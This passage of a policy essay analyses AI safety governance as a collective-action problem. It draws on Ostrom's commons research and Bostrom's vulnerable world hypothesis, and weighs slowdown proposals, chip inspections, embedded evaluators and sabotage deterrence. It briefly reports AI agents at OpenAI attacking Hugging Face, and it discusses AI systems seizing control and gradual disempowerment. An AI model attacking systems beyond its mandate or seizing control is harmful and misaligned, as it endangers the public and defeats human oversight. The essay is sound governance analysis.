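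Many of Ostrom's farmers likewise obeyed a rule only as long as most of their neighbours did. Whether this makes sense for AI depends on the danger. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company's safeguards protect the public less than they otherwise would. But with accidents, a second careless developer raises the chance of disaster. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its system and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. With one of each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 12 percent, but with two careless developers it is 19 percent. Under a strict reading of OpenAI's first condition, the company could relax its safeguards against misuse in some cases but hardly ever its safeguards against losing control.

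Competition gives developers a reason to relax these commitments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for research. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause on competitors may change.

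The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that in that case it would press the US government to regulate.

The third version, published in February 2026, relaxed the policy further. Anthropic had promised to stop training if the necessary safeguards were not ready, regardless of what its rivals did, and it now dropped that promise. It separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and committed to delaying development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while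 competitors were racing ahead.

A promise that applies only to the leader would work well if everyone knew who was leading, but companies can't see each other's unreleased models. If two companies each believed the other was slightly ahead, both would conclude that the promise didn't apply to them. Outside evaluators with access to both could correct the mistake, but doing so would reveal each company's most valuable secret.

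### Calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the statement would help create common knowledge of the possible need to coordinate. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

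In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called more directly for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and that democracies agree on standards and limits to the pace of AI, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. The heads of rival companies also called for slower development that month.

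On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), it creates no legal obligations.

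Two months later, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. He also wants the government to be able to block the release or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

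Anthropic proposed a wait of at least 60 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, but acting alone it adopted a wait of 14 days. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that staff used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The shorter wait is roughly what the theory of collective-action problems would predict, although a reluctance to slow down at all would lead to much the same result.

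Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's own proposal, in which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed capability levels. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by how accurately a model predicts text, but did not specify the exact level.

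An agreed level could partly make up for the threshold uncertainty that ruins cooperation in Barrett's climate model, because everyone could at least see which developers had exceeded it. But the threat of catastrophe would not keep developers below that level, since exceeding it might do no harm. People would have to enforce it, and those who set it would have to leave a wide margin for error.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, rejects the whole campaign. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September Sacks suggested someone had orchestrated an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which helped set off the alarm. He called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He means that established companies want rules that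 protect them from competition.

Sacks has a point about some of the measures, such as audits and licences, whose fixed costs a large company can bear more easily than a small one. His point is less convincing for the waiting period, which would apply only to models that significantly advance the frontier and so would fall mainly on the leaders. Even a self-interested proposal can reduce a shared danger. Ostrom's irrigators, too, wanted rules that kept outsiders off their water. But lawmakers should be more suspicious of the parts that would put little burden on the proposers.

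In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with other governments for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good purposes. The British government has put such an agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids burdening British companies alone, but domestic rules may have to wait for slow negotiations.

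Few of these initiatives oblige anyone to do anything. The table adds two existing laws for comparison.

| Initiative | Whom it commits | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Embarrassment |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, as an experiment | Embarrassment |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Nobody unless lawmakers adopt it | None yet |
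| OpenAI's shared capability levels | Nobody until developers or governments agree | None yet |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody until governments agree | None yet |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers, which must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union's AI Act | Providers of the most capable general models, which must assess and reduce major risks | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

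The two laws keep Ostrom's idea of sanctions but apply them to conduct before a disaster. The California fine is small for a company that spends billions on training. A fine based on turnover grows with the company, but it may still not deter a developer that expects to win the whole market.

### How much time a wait would buy

A waiting period slows the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. This gives people more time to notice a problem between generations, without punishing anyone. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

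The proposed wait would probably provide much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout, these milestones would come about two and four weeks later, respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

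These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They are small partly because research continues during the wait, with the company's staff still using the previous model. The agency in Amodei's plan could also lengthen the wait, and the power to block a dangerous model might gain more time than the wait itself.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In his view, Anthropic proposes to slow down to 85 when it should stop the car. Even if six more generations of models separated today's systems from the dangerous ones, six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

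The comparison also shows that slowing down is worthwhile only if the driver uses the extra time to find out where the edge is. Amodei argues that current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about how AI goes wrong. If he is right, extra months would be valuable, but a few may not be enough.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's pause on a national scale. It exposes the country to more risk than a two-week wait by one company, but it also gives the rival more reason to reciprocate. Lifland argues that a slowdown in one country could not be enough, because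 very low risk would require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

### Checking what rivals do

All these agreements depend on monitoring, the mechanism with the best record in real commons. Embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent to a canal guard. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it was admitting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and the publication of findings. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators and has agreed to an independent assessment by METR.

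METR therefore has inside access to two of the main rivals, which no competitor could have. It made a finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress, which outsiders would otherwise have to guess. But the companies invited the evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them. The most successful monitors Ostrom studied answered to everyone who used the resource. To match that, evaluators would need a legal right to enter and to report their findings to rivals or governments.

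Governments that don't trust each other are unlikely to accept foreign staff inside their companies, so researchers have looked at chips, which are easier to count. Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. A few companies make them, and when assembled in one place they use as much electricity as a city. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model they are working on. A developer would give inspectors a record of its training. The inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

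Inspectors can probably detect a secret run by checking a small random sample of a company's declared chips. If the company uses 5 percent of those chips for the run, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it uses 1 percent, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance. These numbers are almost the same whether the company owns 100,000 chips or a million.

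The arithmetic holds only if inspectors know about all the chips and nobody can fake the fingerprints. A hidden data centre would defeat the scheme, so governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, including millions that companies have already bought. No such system exists on that scale, and the signatories of the July letter acknowledged this when they asked for help building the tools. A developer that expects to win decisively before the system is ready has little reason to fear it.

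Better methods also weaken a limit on computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes just over the limit to train today would take an eighth as much computing in two years. Regulators would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and more often if AI speeds up research.

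The rules that most need checking may be the hardest to check in this way. Inspectors cannot tell from a count of chips whether a company is obeying a waiting period, because the rule lets the company use the new model to serve customers but not to research its successor. They would have to know what people asked the model to do. Lifland prefers caps on the computing that companies use for AI research, which he thinks would pace development better than deciding case by case whether a model's safeguards are good enough. But enforcing caps would still require someone to separate research from other work.

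### The threat of sabotage

States that can't agree on inspections might restrain each other by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would damage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance through it. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the major powers are already close to it.

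The threatened attacks would escalate in steps, from spying to covert interference with training, then open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres or their power supplies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities. The threat replaces punishment after the harm. Like Ostrom's graduated sanctions, the attacks would begin with mild measures, but their target may not have agreed to any rule.

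Sabotage is the only measure here that directly reduces the chance of winning. In the earlier example, racing with a 10 percent chance of ruin was worth 45 points and cooperation was worth 30. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, cooperation is the better choice when the chance of sabotage is above one in three.

The most obvious objection is secrecy. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may be unable to see when a rival is getting dangerously close. A breakthrough in methods might not show up in satellite pictures. A state that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but one that acts on weak evidence may attack a harmless project. Officers judging a nuclear false alarm knew what a missile looked like, but no one knows what the last stage before a decisive AI would look like.

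Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect detection or precise red lines. This is plausible, since even a moderate chance that a rival will discover and wreck a project may deter a state from pursuing it. But imprecise lines give a nervous government more reasons to strike. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), analysts at the research organisation RAND doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under this doctrine a state would attack before its rival has done any harm. The rival might then retaliate with conventional weapons or worse.

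Speed makes the threat less reliable too. Damaging a data centre delays a project, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere, and the state would have to repeat its attacks as new sites opened. If the rival attacked the state's data centres in return, the result would resemble the mutual sabotage in Root's model.

Sabotage also undermines inspection. A government that declares all its data centres gives a rival a list of targets, so it has a reason to hide or bury them, which makes every other agreement harder to verify. The doctrine also applies only to states, so it can't restrain a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, which operate under the same government and can't lawfully damage each other's computers. That government could stop them both by law.

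## What the vulnerable world hypothesis adds

No authority can stop two governments from racing the way a government can stop two companies on its own territory by law. Bostrom counts this lack of authority as part of the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for the current state of the world. In this condition, states can't reliably stop a small group from doing something almost everyone condemns, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. The vulnerable world hypothesis is about what happens if technology keeps advancing while the world stays like this.

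"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" gives less support than one might expect for reading the hypothesis as a warning about unrecoverable mistakes. On that reading, the hypothesis would add irreversibility to the older theory of collective action.

### A disaster with survivors

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

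His formal definition is milder than this picture. It is met if 15 percent of humanity dies or world output falls by half. As a share of the population, that death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The fall in output would far exceed that of the Great Depression, which he puts at 15 percent or less. Either would be horrific, but even that many deaths would leave nearly 7 billion people alive, with governments, libraries and a strong reason to change the rules. Only his existential variant, which he sets aside for most of the paper, requires a permanent loss.

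In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expects that the public would learn from the destruction of a few cities and accept drastic measures, such as confiscating window panes. The measures might still fail, because the ingredients are everywhere and nobody can erase knowledge of the method. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", he writes. The discovery is the irreversible step, and the damage follows one city at a time.

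AI has some of this problem, because other people will still know how to train a dangerous model after its developer deletes it. Everyone could learn the right lesson from a survivable disaster, and any well-funded group could still train another such model. For now, training one takes huge numbers of chips, which limits who can do it, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed.

### Where an AI race fits

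Besides the two types that come from ordinary incentives, Bostrom describes two others. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated users would go ahead with it because they wrongly believe the benefits outweigh the risks.

Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence only in note 29, as a possible Type-2a vulnerability. In unfavourable circumstances, he says, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He cites the model he built with Armstrong and Shulman. He doesn't claim that every race is like this.

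Such a race can end in disaster even if nobody in it wants one. Bostrom gives a variation on "Castle Bravissimo" in which the scientists of the Manhattan Project calculate a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years of study to settle the question. They would want to wait, but they might test the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would accept the risk.

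The boundary with Type-0 depends on what the players would do if they could coordinate. Suppose all the leading AI developers coordinated and launched a system because they all thought it was safe. If they were wrong, commons governance could not have saved them, since nobody broke a rule or gave in to competition. They would have needed better evidence. Real developers disagree so much about the danger that the same race could be a collective-action problem for the cautious ones and an honest mistake for the optimists.

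In Type-2b cases, by contrast, no single actor can do much harm. In "worse global warming", Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20°C. He also considers an action that saves each person who takes it a fixed share of their income, but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough that it took a 2 percent saving to tempt half of them, the change would avert disaster only where the saving lay between those two figures.

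Gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments hand work and decisions to AI step by step, has much the same pattern of incentives. A company that automates a department may save far more than 1 percent of its costs, while its own effect on human influence is tiny. But gradual disempowerment doesn't fit Bostrom's ordinary definition well, because people could lose control of their institutions while output boomed and nobody died. It would count under the existential variant if the loss permanently ruined humanity's prospects. Gradual disempowerment is the AI danger that most resembles an overgrazed pasture, but it may qualify as a vulnerability only because it is irreversible.

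Commons remedies suit Type-2b vulnerabilities best. Bostrom says dangerous emissions take time to build up, so authorities can hold polluters accountable afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, though he notes that charging for immediate harms differs from charging for future ones. Either approach could slow the handover to AI as long as people kept enough power to impose it.

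The same rate of compliance gives much less protection when one breach can cause a catastrophe. The irrigators of Castellón passed up about 97 percent of their chances to steal water. Suppose six AI developers each face ten decisions in which breaking a safety rule would benefit them, and they keep the rule at the same rate. Their restraint prevents 97 percent of the harm if the harm from each breach adds up, but if a single breach is enough for a catastrophe, they have only a 16 percent chance of getting through all 60 decisions safely.

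| Type | A possible AI case | Can penalties after the harm work? | What must work beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | Developers agree that a system is safe and are wrong | No, since nobody broke a rule | Research that finds the hidden danger |
| Type-1 | A widely available model helps anyone make a pandemic virus | Not against people who don't fear punishment | Limits on access and close monitoring of users |
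| Type-2a | A leader launches an unsafe system to keep its lead | Only if the failure is survivable | Limits that bind every leading developer and state |
| Type-2b | Thousands of organisations hand decisions to AI | Yes, while people can still impose them | Protection of people's power to reverse course |

The number of actors who could cause a catastrophe can change over time. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, a problem among a few companies would become a problem among millions of users. Bostrom points out that some catastrophic technologies, which he calls "black balls", may be hard to use at first, which would give governments a few years to control a small group of specialists.

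The small number of players is also an advantage in Type-2a. A change of attitude in a few powerful states could greatly improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe, and Bostrom observes that a first-strike weapon would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But one player's caution may achieve little. Bostrom also doubts that governments would solve the problem by watching their own citizens more closely, since strong control at home has often helped states fight each other.

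### Why Bostrom distrusts improvised cooperation

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a particular danger came clearly into view and then agree on how to stop it. His main evidence is nuclear weapons. For decades both superpowers accepted that they might destroy each other. Disarming would have removed most of the risk and saved much of the spending, which he puts at well over $10 trillion, yet they managed only limited reductions.

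Perhaps nuclear war was not likely enough to make states cooperate, and a greater danger would. Bostrom calls this "shaky ground" for optimism, because a more dangerous technology could strengthen the temptation to cheat as well as the will to cooperate. Advanced AI might do both by raising the reward for winning the race along with the harm from a disaster.

Bostrom also thinks negotiation is too slow. Governments have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, bargain over terms and then build an institution to carry them out. One reluctant country can hold up the process for years, and by the time it is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

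There may be little time between when everyone sees the danger and when protection must be working. Bostrom adds that this interval "could even be negative", meaning that protection may have to be in place before everyone accepts that the danger is real. This could happen if the evidence left room for denial, or if experts could not publish the details without helping someone cause the disaster. Suppose an AI system capable of seizing control will exist in 12 months, and governments need 18 months to set up inspections. If an accident in month 10 convinces the doubters, governments have only two months left to set up the inspections. If only the seizure itself would convince the doubters, governments would start too late to prevent it.

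Events in 2026 partly support his view. Six companies signed the White House accord only ten weeks after OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But the accord has no legal force, so nobody had to negotiate or build a way to enforce it.

The Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom mentions in a note as a success, is better evidence that governments can cooperate in time. But when scientists reported the ozone hole, governments already had a framework agreement under which they could negotiate.

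Bostrom concludes that the capacity to act should exist in advance, even if governments leave much of it unused. For conflicts between states, he wants institutions that can reliably settle the few disputes in which failure would be devastating, including races to develop dangerous technologies. These institutions would not need the power to make states cooperate on anything else.

### Who made the point first

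The idea that some mistakes allow no second try predates the vulnerable world hypothesis of 2019. In 1999, Ostrom and colleagues worried about having only one globe to experiment with. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the idea its standard form. He divided risks into "endurable" ones, from which the victims can recover, and "terminal" ones, which destroy the victims or permanently cripple their prospects. Risks that are both global and terminal are existential, and he argued that people cannot manage these by trial and error.

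The 2002 paper also connected irreversibility with collective action. Bostrom described reductions in existential risk as global public goods, which markets may undersupply, and warned that institutions shaped by other dangers might be inadequate. In a footnote, he acknowledged that people can learn about some existential risks from milder versions, such as the impacts of small meteors, but he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent.

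In 2014 the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues drew a stricter conclusion than the 2019 paper's in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. People often prepare for a disaster only after one has happened, and they argued that treating ruin this way guarantees extinction. They considered the harm from ruin infinite, so that no benefit could outweigh even a small chance of it, and they wanted anyone proposing a potentially ruinous action to prove it safe first.

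Nielsen writes that many authors had discussed vulnerable worlds, but that Bostrom's is the first in-depth analysis he knows of. Nielsen's own example is closer to an unrecoverable mistake than "easy nukes" is. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary flames, so its inhabitants have never seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and with a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, someone could start a blaze that spread across the sand and burned everything in its path. The inhabitants' ignorance of chemistry would be their main protection, but with no small fires to learn from, they could discover the danger in advance only by learning more chemistry.

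The structural-risk view also came earlier, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which appeared in February, nine months before *Global Policy* published Bostrom's paper. The two arguments may have influenced each other, since Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm.

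Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour has little effect on the risk. Their example is a crash in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors'. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

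They also considered how AI might change the incentives themselves. If it helped a state find its rival's missiles and submarines, even a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. This is very close to Bostrom's standard Type-2a case, an imagined technology that makes missile submarines easy to track.

This argument does not depend on irreversibility. The structural view applies to a single road death as well as to a nuclear war, and it already includes the advice to prepare early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to work on shared norms and institutions in calm times, so they would not have to argue about "the process of deliberation itself" during a crisis. They thought success would require a common definition of the problem, agreed limits, a way to monitor them and credible punishment, a list that overlaps with much of Ostrom's work on governing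 commons.

Bostrom's hypothesis is bolder than the structural view because it predicts where continued progress leads. Analysts can use the structural view to decide where to look for causes, but *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that it would have vague boundaries as a category of risks. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

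### Irreversibility or reliability

The best argument that irreversibility is the important addition is that it rules out waiting. Suppose a disaster would halve world output for ten years without killing anyone, which is at the edge of Bostrom's definition. The disaster would cost five years of output, and a safeguard that cost 2 percent of output a year would take 250 years to cost as much. A society that expected the disaster in three centuries could reasonably let the survivors build the safeguard afterward, but one that expected it in 50 years should start building now. Extinction would leave no survivors to build it. Many people who worry about AI fear extinction or a permanent loss of control, so for them the existential variant matters more than the main hypothesis.

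But we can infer little about what a safeguard should be like from irreversibility alone. Ostrom and Stern both knew that the planet might offer no second chance, and both still expected lessons from local commons to help. Bostrom is more distinctive in asking how reliable the safeguard has to be. He wants police who can make mass destruction "virtually impossible" for any small group, and global institutions that hold even when a state has very strong reasons to cheat. No irrigation district has needed safeguards that reliable, because it could survive a few thefts.

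This demand for reliability doesn't depend on irreversibility. In the example of the 60 decisions, the chance of a breach is the same whether the resulting catastrophe kills 15 percent of humanity or everyone. Reliability is essential because one act does so much damage, and irreversibility makes reliability even more valuable. The paper better supports this reading, since its definition, leading example and most of its policy discussion concern disasters that some people would survive.

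Compliance by five of six major users would be a good result for most commons. If five of six leading AI developers obeyed a framework, it might slow the race, but the sixth would still be free to cause the catastrophe. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, preventing catastrophe would therefore require a level of compliance that the record of voluntary agreements gives little reason to expect.

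### Rulers whom nobody could remove

An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also fail irreversibly. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. A world government would also have no neighbours whose mistakes it could learn from, as separate communities do. A permanent tyranny could qualify as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2002 definition, which includes a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential.

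The powers would be a risk even if left unused, because a later ruler could simply switch them on. Bostrom calls such a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism". He still thinks the risk might be worth taking, because a careful system built in calm times could keep frightened governments from building a worse one in a crisis. He admits that he says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks of strong global governance. He gives a reason in favour of it, which other reasons might outweigh.

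The danger of a world authority depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose it has a 0.1 percent chance each year of falling to rulers whom nobody can remove. The chance is about 1 percent over ten years, 10 percent over a century and 39 percent over five centuries. If the authority eliminated a 10 percent risk of catastrophe during the first decade of a new technology, it would be worth having for that decade, but not if it lasted for centuries. A fixed end date would help, though rulers who had captured the authority would ignore it. Taleb and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to repeated risks of ruin, but their principle can't settle the choice when both the danger and the remedy might lead to ruin.

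*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* tentatively rejects worldwide surveillance because it would raise the chance of permanent totalitarian rule. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further and argues that such a government would probably increase the danger of catastrophe. To prevent catastrophes, it would first have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back industries that might create rivals, and develop dangerous weapons for itself. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not use it. Many governments, for example, keep fossil fuel subsidies that they could end tomorrow.

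One reader replied that Bostrom discusses these dangers and never presents his proposal as a complete answer. The essayist conceded some careless wording but still thought even the narrower claim was wrong. The essayist prefers faster progress, hoping that protective inventions will arrive soon after harmful ones. This could work for dangers that stay survivable for a while, but it offers little protection if the first failure is terminal, because the protective invention would have to arrive before that failure.

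Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, mostly accepts Bostrom's framework but thinks it concentrates on responses that come too late, because policing and global governance matter only once a dangerous technology exists. He would rather map how inventions lead to one another, so that people can identify the most dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid inventing them. This advice comes late for AI because companies are already building it, but researchers could still try to identify the most dangerous ways of developing it.

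Ćirković also suspects that oppression produces some of the people who would want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it. If the idea is right, a harsh surveillance state would create more of the people it was meant to stop.

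These criticisms apply most strongly to Type-1 dangers, for which Bostrom imagines that everyone on Earth might wear a device with cameras and microphones. Restraining an AI race among a few developers should require much less surveillance. Inspectors would need access to data centres and chip sales records, but not to private homes. However, whoever decided which organisation may train the most powerful models would still hold enormous power. Advanced AI could also make bad rulers harder to remove. Bostrom imagines an AI police force that suppresses all resistance, and robots that replace the workers rulers now depend on. But he thinks such rulers might also have less reason to kill their own people.

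Bostrom acknowledges that one superpower could, in theory, provide the global governance the hypothesis requires if it was dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else. Some of the racers hope to win that kind of dominance, so a government could use the hypothesis to justify developing AI faster.

Dividing control among several parties is the obvious protection against misrule. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only when independent parties all give permission. Suppose that an agency needs the consent of three governments to shut down an AI project. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands, the chance that all three do is 0.1 percent. But if each also has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an urgent shutdown, the agency will fail to act 27 percent of the time. Letting any two of the three approve a shutdown would cut the chance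 of failing to act to about 3 percent, but raise the chance of misuse to about the same level. That may be a better compromise, but 3 percent is still a high chance of failure if a single missed shutdown could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
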